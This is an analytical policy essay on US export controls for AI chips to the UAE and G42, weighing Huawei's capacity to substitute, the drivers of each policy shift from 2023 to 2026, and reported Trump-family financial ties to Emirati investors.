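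Theft and leaks are also the hardest of these risks to rule out. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Tests by outside hackers and prompt reports of break-ins would show how well a site is defended, and a traced copy of a stolen model would prove that the defences had failed. Several years without a detected theft or leak would be much weaker evidence, because a careful spy would leave no trace. The missile allegation is different because it concerns whether something happened, and US officials could do a lot to settle it by declassifying what they have.

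## Whether the UAE would have turned to Chinese chips

Supporters of the sales argue that if the UAE cannot get enough American chips, it will fill its data centres with Huawei's. This is a good reason to sell only if China has AI chips to spare, those chips are good enough for what the UAE wants to do, the UAE is willing to accept the cost of switching, and the switch would hurt the United States more than the sales would.

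The argument that the UAE would have turned to Chinese chips mainly concerns the 100,000 chips a year reportedly meant for G42. Under the terms reported in May 2025, American companies would get the other four-fifths of the 500,000 chips a year. Microsoft was very unlikely to install Huawei processors in Abu Dhabi, and if Washington had refused its licences, it would have built elsewhere or not at all. The UAE could have offered the sites to Chinese cloud companies, but they were not building on that scale abroad. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire found no evidence of any data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran with a large cluster of AI chips.

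### How many chips China could spare

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. He said "most or all" would go to companies in China, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. But he warned against "a false sense of security", as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported.

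Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. That is four times Kessler's figure and slightly more than the 800,000 that McGuire had treated as a very aggressive assumption.

Kessler may still have been right, because he was estimating how many chips Huawei could make that year. Huawei also had a stockpile of 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some of the 812,000 chips were probably made with dies from that stock, which Huawei can't lawfully replenish. But the 200,000 figure was far too low as a measure of how many chips China had available in 2025.

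Huawei would still have had difficulty supplying G42. According to McGuire, the best American chips have about five times the computing power (TPP) of Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. By that measure, matching 100,000 Nvidia GB300s would take about 500,000 910Cs. For 16-bit calculations, the ratio is closer to three to one, so it would take about 310,000. G42 would have needed roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the AI chips Huawei shipped in China that year, when Chinese demand already exceeded a million chips.

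McGuire also wrote that the 35,000 GB300s approved for the UAE were equivalent to half of Huawei's 2025 production, using his high estimate of 800,000 chips. At five 910Cs to one GB300, they equal only 175,000 910Cs, or about 22 per cent of that estimate. His comparison works if each GB300 is a module with two AI chips, or if Huawei made 400,000 chips, his middle estimate. In each case, China could have matched G42's first licence only by diverting many chips from its own companies.

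By late 2026 Huawei had newer chips but still very few to spare. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that supply fell far short of Chinese demand and that the company did not plan a full expansion abroad. It had sent very small quantities to a few countries, and would put Chinese customers first and serve foreign ones who could not buy elsewhere or insisted on an alternative, according to *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), an account of the session on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Xu expected global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later. His colleague Liao Heng expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training the largest models within two years, each needing a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Those laboratories alone would need at least 1.2 million chips.

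Huawei's prices and sales are consistent with a shortage. The company had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the older 910C had sold out there by August. Tom's Hardware cites a *Financial Times* report that Beijing told Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia chips to their overseas operations. This would make them more dependent on Huawei at home, and may have made the shortage worse.

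American policy could ease that shortage. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had previously allowed there. McGuire warned that large H200 sales would let China export its own chips without slowing its AI industry. The administration would then have helped create the competitor it cites as a reason for selling to the Gulf. Sales on that scale had not happened by the summer of 2026. Licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

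### What Huawei offered abroad

Advisor Perspectives reported that in July 2025 Huawei was approaching potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering its older Ascend 910B chips in quantities in the low thousands. It was not prepared to export the 910C, but it offered remote access to a system in China that linked 384 of them.

None of these approaches had produced a final deal. Emirati organisations, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one source described talks with its data and AI authority as advanced.

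Trump's officials drew opposite conclusions from Huawei's offers. Those who favoured the Gulf deals wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could win customers with a few chips and then ship them many more. Others thought Washington could take its time because Huawei was offering only a few thousand second-best chips, and that Nvidia's dominance gave Washington the leverage to demand stricter security.

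Events over the next year mostly supported the officials who wanted to wait. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips. According to Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, 1,408 of them were Huawei's top Ascend 950s, for training models. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) reported that this would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. At five Huawei chips to one GB300, the whole bid is equivalent to about 400 GB300s, or roughly 1 per cent of G42's first licence.

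Still, Huawei was now offering a foreign government its newest chips, which it had refused to do a year earlier. Malaysia was also considering Huawei's 910C chips for a $494 million national AI project, though Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the country had not announced a supplier.

The State Department responded to the Egyptian bid by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Washington could have done the same in Abu Dhabi if Huawei had made a serious offer there, rather than approving sales in advance to keep Huawei out. But a counteroffer would have helped little if BIS had then taken a year to license the chips.

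### Whether the chips are good enough

The 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's TPP, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whom McGuire cites, say it performs about 60 per cent as well in practice. McGuire expected the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen from five times in 2025 to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. He is a former Biden official and was arguing for keeping the controls, but he took the specifications from the two companies' published plans.

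Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Xu said the company had delivered more than a thousand systems, each with 384 910C chips. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thought such designs were narrowing the effective gap. But this approach requires Huawei to make several times as many chips for each customer, so it works least well when chips are scarce.

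Software used to be the other big obstacle, because most AI developers had learned to write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Liao said this had changed a great deal in 18 months, as new programming languages made it easier to get good results from other chips. He works for Huawei, but DeepSeek's work gives his view some independent support. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips, and later published tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

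In September 2026, leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used Chinese chips more for running the finished models. Huawei's 950DT systems, which it intended mainly for training, were still in testing. An Emirati ministry could probably have run a chatbot on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they would have been a poor substitute for Nvidia's for training a leading model, which some of the country's rulers want to do.

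### Whether the UAE would have switched

Switching to Chinese chips would have been easiest in 2023, when G42 still had Huawei equipment in its data centres, but G42 moved towards American suppliers. The new American licence rule carried a presumption of approval, so it did not force G42 to look elsewhere. Abu Dhabi had some leverage from the threat of switching, and G42 gave up much of it for the prospect of better chips.

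The threat looked more serious in 2024, when licensing had slowed and Microsoft and an Emirati official both described heavy Chinese lobbying. Even then, G42 continued to remove its Chinese hardware.

The best direct evidence is the UAE's lack of interest when Huawei offered it chips in July 2025. The UAE was still waiting for American chips then, because the Commerce Department had not yet approved shipments for the deals announced during Trump's visit in May. But according to press reports, it had also just been promised half a million Nvidia chips a year, and it would have been foolish to endanger that for a few thousand Huawei 910Bs. Its response to a delay doesn't show what it would have done if Washington had refused the chips for good.

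No administration proposed permanently refusing to sell chips to the UAE, and even the diffusion rule, the harshest of the policies, only capped sales. The rule's critics expected the cap to push the UAE towards Chinese systems, but buying Huawei chips to exceed it would have put the UAE's access to American chips at risk. BIS's May 2025 guidance added a legal risk by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips without approval could bring penalties. After China objected, Commerce deleted the words "anywhere in the world" from the guidance but kept the warning about penalties.

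By late 2026 G42 could buy Nvidia chips without a licence and did not need Huawei's. If BIS lets that approval lapse in April 2027, Huawei will have better chips than it did in 2025, but Chinese customers will probably still be waiting for them. A refusal in 2029 or later could be more likely to push G42 to Huawei, if Xu is right about when the shortage will end.

### How much a switch would hurt

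In the short run, Huawei sales to the UAE might even have helped the United States in its competition with China. As long as Chinese companies can't get enough chips, every Ascend processor sold to the UAE leaves one fewer for companies like DeepSeek. That shortage is also a reason to doubt that Beijing would have allowed large exports.

The long-run harm is more plausible. Huawei would gain revenue, experience of running large systems abroad, and developers who know its software. Nvidia described a similar problem in China in its August 2026 quarterly report, saying that its limited access to the market was helping competitors build up their customers and developers, according to 虎嗅网. The Gulf is a smaller market than China, but a successful project there would help Huawei sell its chips elsewhere.

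It is less clear that the UAE would have been stuck with Huawei. G42 prefers software that runs on many kinds of chip, so Huawei would have found it as hard to lock G42 in as Microsoft would. If the UAE had bought a few thousand Ascend chips in 2025, Washington could probably have won it back with a better offer. A country that had built its government services and data centres around Huawei over several years would be much harder to win back.

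### Computing power that leaves the United States

Other critics worried more about the supply of chips in the United States than about who would supply the UAE. According to CEPA, Senate Democrats objected in 2025 that the Gulf deals would deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here".

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026. A UAE allocation of 500,000 would be about 7.4 per cent of that output. G42 would get a fifth of the allocation, or about 1.5 per cent of the output, and American companies would own the rest of the allocation. The loss to American developers is therefore modest, unless other countries get similar deals.

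If American developers are short of chips, they lose out when chips go to G42. If they have chips but lack the powered data centres to run them, building in Abu Dhabi could add to total computing capacity. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* pointed out that slow permits and limited new power constrain American data centres, while the Gulf has money, energy and accommodating rules. McGuire, however, wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. Both shortages are probably real, and which matters more will vary by company and year.

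CEPA warned that if American cloud companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, the Emirati and Saudi governments would gain long-term leverage over the United States. American ownership of the data centers doesn't remove that leverage, since the host government can still control the land and the electricity. Owners can also lose access because of a third country's actions, as when Iranian attacks took Amazon's servers in the UAE offline in March 2026.

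The administration replied that the UAE had promised to match its own data centres with American ones. The UAE has also pledged up to $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States across all industries, according to 香港中通社's *阿聯酋配合美打伊朗 獲AI芯片“綠燈”* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report.

The matching promise would do more to relieve a shortage of power than a shortage of chips. Emirati money could pay for a power station or a grid connection in Texas, although it couldn't make officials issue permits faster, but a new American data centre would compete for chips with the one in Abu Dhabi. To judge the promise's value, outsiders would need a list of the American sites the UAE has paid for, with each site's capacity and the date it began operating.

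## What drove each change

Fear of China best explains the Biden administration's policies, although it doesn't explain why the January 2025 cap covered so many countries with no special link to China. The May 2025 reversal came after Trump officials who thought the United States would stay ahead by selling chips abroad won an argument with their colleagues. The Iran war is the best explanation for the timing and breadth of the July 2026 upgrade. Emirati investment helped bring about both later changes. Investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon also bought almost half of a Trump family business, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether that influenced policy.

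These explanations predict different things. If officials feared China, they would have made access depend on a buyer's Chinese ties. If they wanted Emirati money, they would have withheld approvals until the investments were made. If they were responding to lobbying, the terms would have suited the lobbyists. If they were rewarding the UAE for help in a war, the reward would have come after the help and included more than chips.

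### The 2023 controls

Concern about China appears to have driven the restrictions on sales. Jake Sullivan raised G42's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoon about two months before Nvidia disclosed its licence requirement, and the October rule presumed approval for Emirati companies but denial for Chinese-owned ones.

The CIA also sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted with American technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he left a senior post in Washington and worked under diplomatic cover at the US embassy. He examined G42's leadership, partners and security practices.

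The other explanations fit the 2023 rule poorly. Nvidia wanted to sell in the Gulf, but the rule still required it to apply for licences. The presumption of approval helped Nvidia, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same presumption to most of the countries it added, so this is weak evidence of lobbying by Nvidia or the UAE. If officials had wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States, they would have capped the number of chips exported, which the rule did not do.

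G42's conduct probably mattered more for the private letters in August than for the public rule in October. The UAE would have needed licences under that rule even if G42 had never bought anything from Huawei, because the country was already listed over missile concerns.

### The 2024 bargain

US officials offered the UAE chips in exchange for a break with Chinese suppliers, which suggests that they cared about both China and sales. Refusing the UAE's requests would have been the safest choice if China had been their only concern, and they would have approved the requests quickly if they had cared only about sales.

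Sheikh Tahnoon of the UAE approached the Biden White House for chips and met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on his yacht, according to a September 2025 *New York Times* investigation, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. The investigation drew on correspondence and interviews with more than 75 people. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled telling the sheikh to choose between the United States and China as a technology partner.

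Gannon's job changed as the talks went on. According to The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials learned through him what Washington expected G42 to change before it could have sensitive technology. G42's later moves away from Chinese equipment helped make Microsoft's April 2024 investment possible. Gannon's role as an intelligence officer passing on these demands is good evidence that security concerns shaped the bargain.

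Emirati investment in America is a weak explanation for US policy in 2024, because the best-known investment, Microsoft's in G42, went from an American company to an Emirati one. Business interests had some influence, since Microsoft wanted the deal and Raimondo helped broker it, but the chips that followed were few and came with strict conditions.

The timing of the first reported Microsoft licence, in September 2024, is harder to explain. That month the UAE's president visited Washington, and Semafor reported that G42 had removed its Chinese hardware. The US could have granted the licence to reward G42 for meeting a security condition, as a diplomatic gesture to the UAE, or for both reasons.

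Disagreement within the administration helps explain why approval took so long. Gannon's mission reportedly eased suspicions of G42 among intelligence officials, but Pentagon officials still doubted in mid-2024 that the company would break completely with China.

### The middle-tier placement

Two of the explanations predict different terms in the January 2025 diffusion rule. If officials were mainly worried about the UAE's ties to China, we would expect the rule to give the UAE worse terms than countries without such ties. If they mainly wanted to keep the largest AI clusters in the United States and a few allied countries, we would expect it to cap chip exports to most of the world, whatever each country's relations with Beijing.

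The theory about clusters explains the rule better than fear of China does. The UAE got the same allocation as Poland and Switzerland. Even Microsoft, which nobody suspected of working for China, could not have trained the most advanced closed models in Abu Dhabi. Fear of China probably helps explain why the UAE was not among the 18 exempted places, but it can't explain the whole cap.

Biden officials may have had a more specific reason to distrust G42. The company allegedly passed on technology used in Chinese missiles, though the allegation became public only in October 2025. The *Financial Times* attributed it to "Biden spies" in the headline of an article cited in *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the technology was reportedly meant to improve the targeting and flight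 systems of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17.

Officials who believed this intelligence had a strong reason not to exempt the UAE. But the Biden administration had approved chips for Microsoft's site in Abu Dhabi a few months earlier. Perhaps officials thought the licence conditions were strong enough, or didn't all find the intelligence convincing. No public account describes them debating the UAE's tier in particular, so the best evidence of their reasons is the design of the rule.

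BIS issued the rule despite lobbying against it. CFR says that leading AI developers and cloud companies opposed it, and that many middle-tier governments, particularly in the Gulf, were furious. The rule gave the largest American cloud companies a generous route into countries like the UAE. This may reflect their influence, but it also follows from the security argument, since BIS trusted American operators more than foreign ones.

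The date is easier to explain, because Biden was about to leave office.

### The May 2025 reversal

That week, the Trump administration dropped a rule that capped AI chip exports to more than a hundred countries and agreed to a very large deal with one of them, the UAE. The two decisions may have had different causes.

Emirati influence is a poor explanation for dropping the rule, because dropping it also helped Poland and India. With its views on AI, the Trump administration would probably have done so whatever the UAE did. American technology companies had been attacking the rule since before BIS published it, and the new administration had a different theory of how to stay ahead. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. CFR compares the older approach to nuclear non-proliferation, which tried to limit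 how many countries had a dangerous technology. The new approach was to spread American technology and keep China's out.

The terms for the UAE were less predictable because some of Trump's officials wanted a much stricter policy. David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, was promoting a plan for AI chips that he and his colleagues called "America First." The *Times* investigation reported that it would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. A G42 executive had said in 2024 that he could accept a delay of about six months.

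In early April Trump dismissed six National Security Council officials, including Feith, after a roughly half-hour meeting with Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist. Loomer said she objected to Feith partly because of his father's political views, and that her objection had nothing to do with the chip talks. If so, the officials who wanted tighter limits lost a leading advocate largely by accident.

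David Sacks then became a key negotiator. From late April he argued in meetings that, with suitable safeguards, chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited. In early May officials received an emailed proposal to raise the UAE's supply from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. According to the investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner, several top officials tried to block or toughen it. They had hoped the UAE would promise in advance to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies.

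Sacks replied that more demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, told senior White House officials that it was vital to finish the deal before the president's trip to the region, according to two people familiar with the matter. That deadline helps explain why the governments announced a huge campus without publishing any safeguards.

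Journalists were already describing the split in May 2025. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that senior officials were trying to slow the Gulf deals, and *Has Trump sold out US tech's future?* (Mickle and Swanson, 2025) also described a divided government. The losing side therefore did not invent the dispute afterwards, though some of the detail comes from unnamed officials who may have wanted to make the winners look bad.

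The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the change in officials' thinking, since Sacks held a view that many technology executives shared. When Sheikh Tahnoon came to Washington in March 2025, his visitors included Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined by video. Nvidia had also wanted to sell to the UAE under Biden, but had been allowed to sell much less. Because the companies wanted much the same thing under both administrations, the new officials probably made more difference than the lobbying did.

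Emirati money appealed to Trump officials. Sacks said the choice was whether Gulf countries would be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." The administration said the Emiratis would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American industry over a decade in return for the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon had also met Trump at the White House in 2025 to tell him about the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge.

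### Why the chips took so long

In the months after the announcement, officials had to decide whether to issue licences, so that period is a good test of how strongly investment and China still influenced policy.

Concern about China and unfinished Emirati investments in the US both delayed the chip exports. Middle East Eye attributed the July 2025 delay to concern about China. In October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalise their US investments before he approved exports. investingLive (2025), which summarised that article, said the promised investments had not yet materialised and that worries about China had further complicated the talks. Tom's Hardware reported that the wait frustrated Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and several officials.

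American companies got their licences before G42 did. Microsoft said the Commerce Department had approved licences in September 2025 for it to ship more than 60,000 chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards (Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025)). The licences reported in October, which Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) called an initial step in carrying out the May agreement, were also for American customers. This sequence makes sense if officials still distrusted G42. If they had been waiting only for money, they would have had little reason to treat G42 differently from Microsoft.

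That distrust faded, or at least stopped being decisive. The *Financial Times* reported the missile allegation against G42 on 25 October, and less than four weeks later the Commerce Department licensed up to 35,000 chips for the company.

### The Trump family's dealings with Emirati buyers

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump, Witkoff and their sons launched in 2024. Four days before Trump's inauguration, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in the company for a 49 per cent stake. Both men also hold top positions at G42. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the deal a year later. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed that the transaction took place, according to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

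| Date | Business dealings | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants sign for 49 per cent of World Liberty | Biden is still president |
| March 2025 | World Liberty announces USD1, a digital currency worth one dollar | Trump hosts Sheikh Tahnoon for dinner |
| Early April 2025 | | Trump dismisses Feith |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance | Officials receive the proposal for 500,000 chips a year |
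| 13 to 15 May 2025 | | The administration drops the diffusion rule and announces the UAE deal |
| 19 November 2025 | | The Commerce Department licenses chips for G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The *Journal* reveals the World Liberty stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | BIS lets G42 buy chips without a licence |

Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front from the sale of the stake, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. ChinaTechNews reported that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, citing Trump's financial disclosure, put his gain from the deal at $263 million. Adding these figures together may count some of the same money twice.

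MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, invested the $2 billion in the Binance exchange rather than in World Liberty. World Liberty still benefits because it can invest the dollars behind USD1 and keep the return. A 4 per cent return would be $80 million a year, and Bloomberg calculated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

G42 and World Liberty also had people in common. Fiacc Larkin, a G42 executive, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025 while keeping his job at G42. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say that Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment.

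Warren called the arrangement "corruption, plain and simple", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). David Wachsman, a World Liberty spokesman, called any link between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had played any role in the deal. The White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest.

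Accounts of Witkoff's role differ. The *Times* reported that he pushed for the chip deal while his family's company, World Liberty, was securing business from MGX. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them. The White House counsel said Witkoff stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. Yet a disclosure showed that he still had a financial interest in World Liberty in August 2025, three months after the company said he was divesting.

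Sacks's position also drew complaints from colleagues. A fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon invested early in Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, though Craft called the Emirati share tiny. The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver on 31 March 2025 and said he had no financial interest in the UAE chip deal.

#### What the order of events can show

The investment came before the favourable decisions, so it could have caused them. But Trump's election, Vance's speech, the industry's campaign against the diffusion rule, Feith's dismissal and the $1.4 trillion pledge also came before them, so the order of events can't show which of these mattered.

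The election could also have caused both the investment and the chip deal. It made a stake in a Trump family company more attractive to a foreign government, and it put people in office who already wanted to sell chips abroad. The two deals could therefore have happened close together without either being made in exchange for the other. The Emiratis may also have hoped to buy influence and got none, or got only goodwill that cannot be measured. The *Times* reporters found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

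Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy steps that helped the UAE after the investment, including arms sales and a pardon for Binance's founder. The list shows that the administration was generous, but it is less useful for explaining why, because it leaves out the times when the UAE didn't get what it wanted. G42 waited six months for a licence, and the October licences reported by Middle East Eye included no chips for the company. The delay suggests that Sheikh Tahnoon's investment didn't buy the policy, though officials who knew nothing about the investment could also have caused it.

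Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, got a licence of the same size on the same day as G42, although the World Liberty investors were Emirati. This suggests the administration was willing to sell to rich Gulf partners in general. It doesn't rule out special treatment for the UAE in other respects, such as how little the White House asked of it in May 2025.

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar argument when members of Congress questioned him. He said the charge of improper conduct assumed the UAE had gained technology it would not otherwise have got, and that this was untrue "because we want to export AI chips" (MEXC). He was right that the charge depends on what would have happened without the investment. But a general wish to export chips doesn't explain the number of chips, G42's share or the lack of firm promises about China.

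The evidence for a conflict of interest is much stronger than the evidence for an exchange of favors. A conflict can exist without proof of an exchange. Ethics rules are meant to keep officials out of matters that could enrich them or their relatives, because outsiders can rarely tell afterwards what influenced a decision.

### The July 2026 upgrade

The upgrade came less than five months after the war with Iran began in February 2026, and in this case reporting connects the two. Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war started, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which summarises another *Wall Street Journal* article. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

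The UAE had done much to justify a reward. According to a summary of the *Journal* article published by Libnanews (2026), it carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Many outlets, including Axios and Hindustan Times, repeated the claim that the chips were a reward, but their reports are all based on the *Journal* article and don't confirm the claim independently.

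The contents of the rule suggest that the administration wanted to do more than sell AI chips. It could have approved G42 and left the rest of the UAE's status alone, but BIS also removed restrictions connected with drones and missiles and made it easier for the Emirati armed forces to get American equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the change should shorten procurement times and simplify maintenance. During the war, the US also approved about $7 billion of weapons for the UAE that it did not have to announce, including Patriot missiles worth about $5.6 billion, according to Middle East Online, citing the *Journal*.

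Help in the war does not fully explain the change, since Israel fought alongside the United States from the start and did not get the same export status. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years. The UAE also had the defence title and a large investment programme. The war most likely gave the Emiratis the chance to win something they had long wanted from an administration that was already selling them chips.

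The reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register (the defence partnership, the war and Emirati investment) are consistent with this. BIS also wrote that the chip access was in line with the May 2025 agreement. An agency chooses such reasons to defend a decision, so they are better evidence of what the administration wanted people to believe than of which reason mattered most.

The investment figure can't explain the timing, because the UAE was already a large investor when Trump's officials were still refusing to license chips for G42. It may help explain why the reward included chips. Just Security wrote that officials probably wanted to restart stalled AI investments as well as reward a supporter in the war. Emirati leaders had been growing frustrated with the United States. Freifeld noted that the change would also create revenue for American technology companies. Those companies got better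 terms than G42, since their approval has no expiry date. Lobbying or the old preference for American operators could explain this.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Journal* that being a good partner against Iran doesn't prove that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. That is a fair objection to the decision, but the US may still have made it to reward the UAE for that partnership.

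Just Security added that the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon "may also have helped". The part of the rule that best fits this suspicion is BIS's promise to view favourably applications involving MGX, the investment company that had used the Trump family's digital currency. The war doesn't explain that promise. An innocent explanation is that MGX invests heavily in AI and data centres. ChinaTechNews reported that nothing in the rule showed that the crypto dealings had influenced it, but an agency would be unlikely to mention that in a regulation.

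Outsiders still don't know who first proposed the upgrade or which departments agreed to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that he had never discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. He did not say whether Lutnick had. In August two Democrats on the committee, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick whether he had (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026)). They also asked whether the White House had requested the change and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments had approved it.

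The records they requested could show what drove the upgrade. The war influenced the decision less than the administration has suggested if BIS was already preparing the upgrade before February 2026, and more if the White House ordered it soon after the Emiratis asked. Messages connecting the decision to World Liberty would be the first direct evidence for the corruption allegation.

### How much continued from Biden to Trump

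Some of the contrast between the administrations is exaggerated. Both used access to chips to get something from the UAE, and both relied on the licence requirement that Biden's officials introduced in 2023. That requirement outlived the diffusion rule, so Lutnick could still withhold licences in the summer of 2025. Both administrations also licensed chips for Microsoft under security conditions, and the defence title that BIS cited in July 2026 came from Biden.

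CFR traces the chip restrictions on countries such as China to Trump's first administration. From 2023 until early 2026, the UAE faced much the same procedure under both presidents. It asked for chips, the US government stated its conditions, officials argued, and the government then issued a limited number of licences.

The two administrations wanted different things in return for chips. Biden's officials mainly asked G42 to give up Chinese technology and accept checks, and they offered few chips. Trump's officials asked for investment, offered many more chips and left most of the security terms until later. Officials who wanted firmer promises about China were still in the government in 2025, but they could only delay the sales. These differences were substantive, and they follow closely from who had the president's support.

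The continuity argument is weakest for the July 2026 rule. Before then, officials could ask the UAE for something each time G42 wanted more chips. With the rule, they gave up that leverage until at least April 2027, in exchange for wartime help the UAE had already provided.
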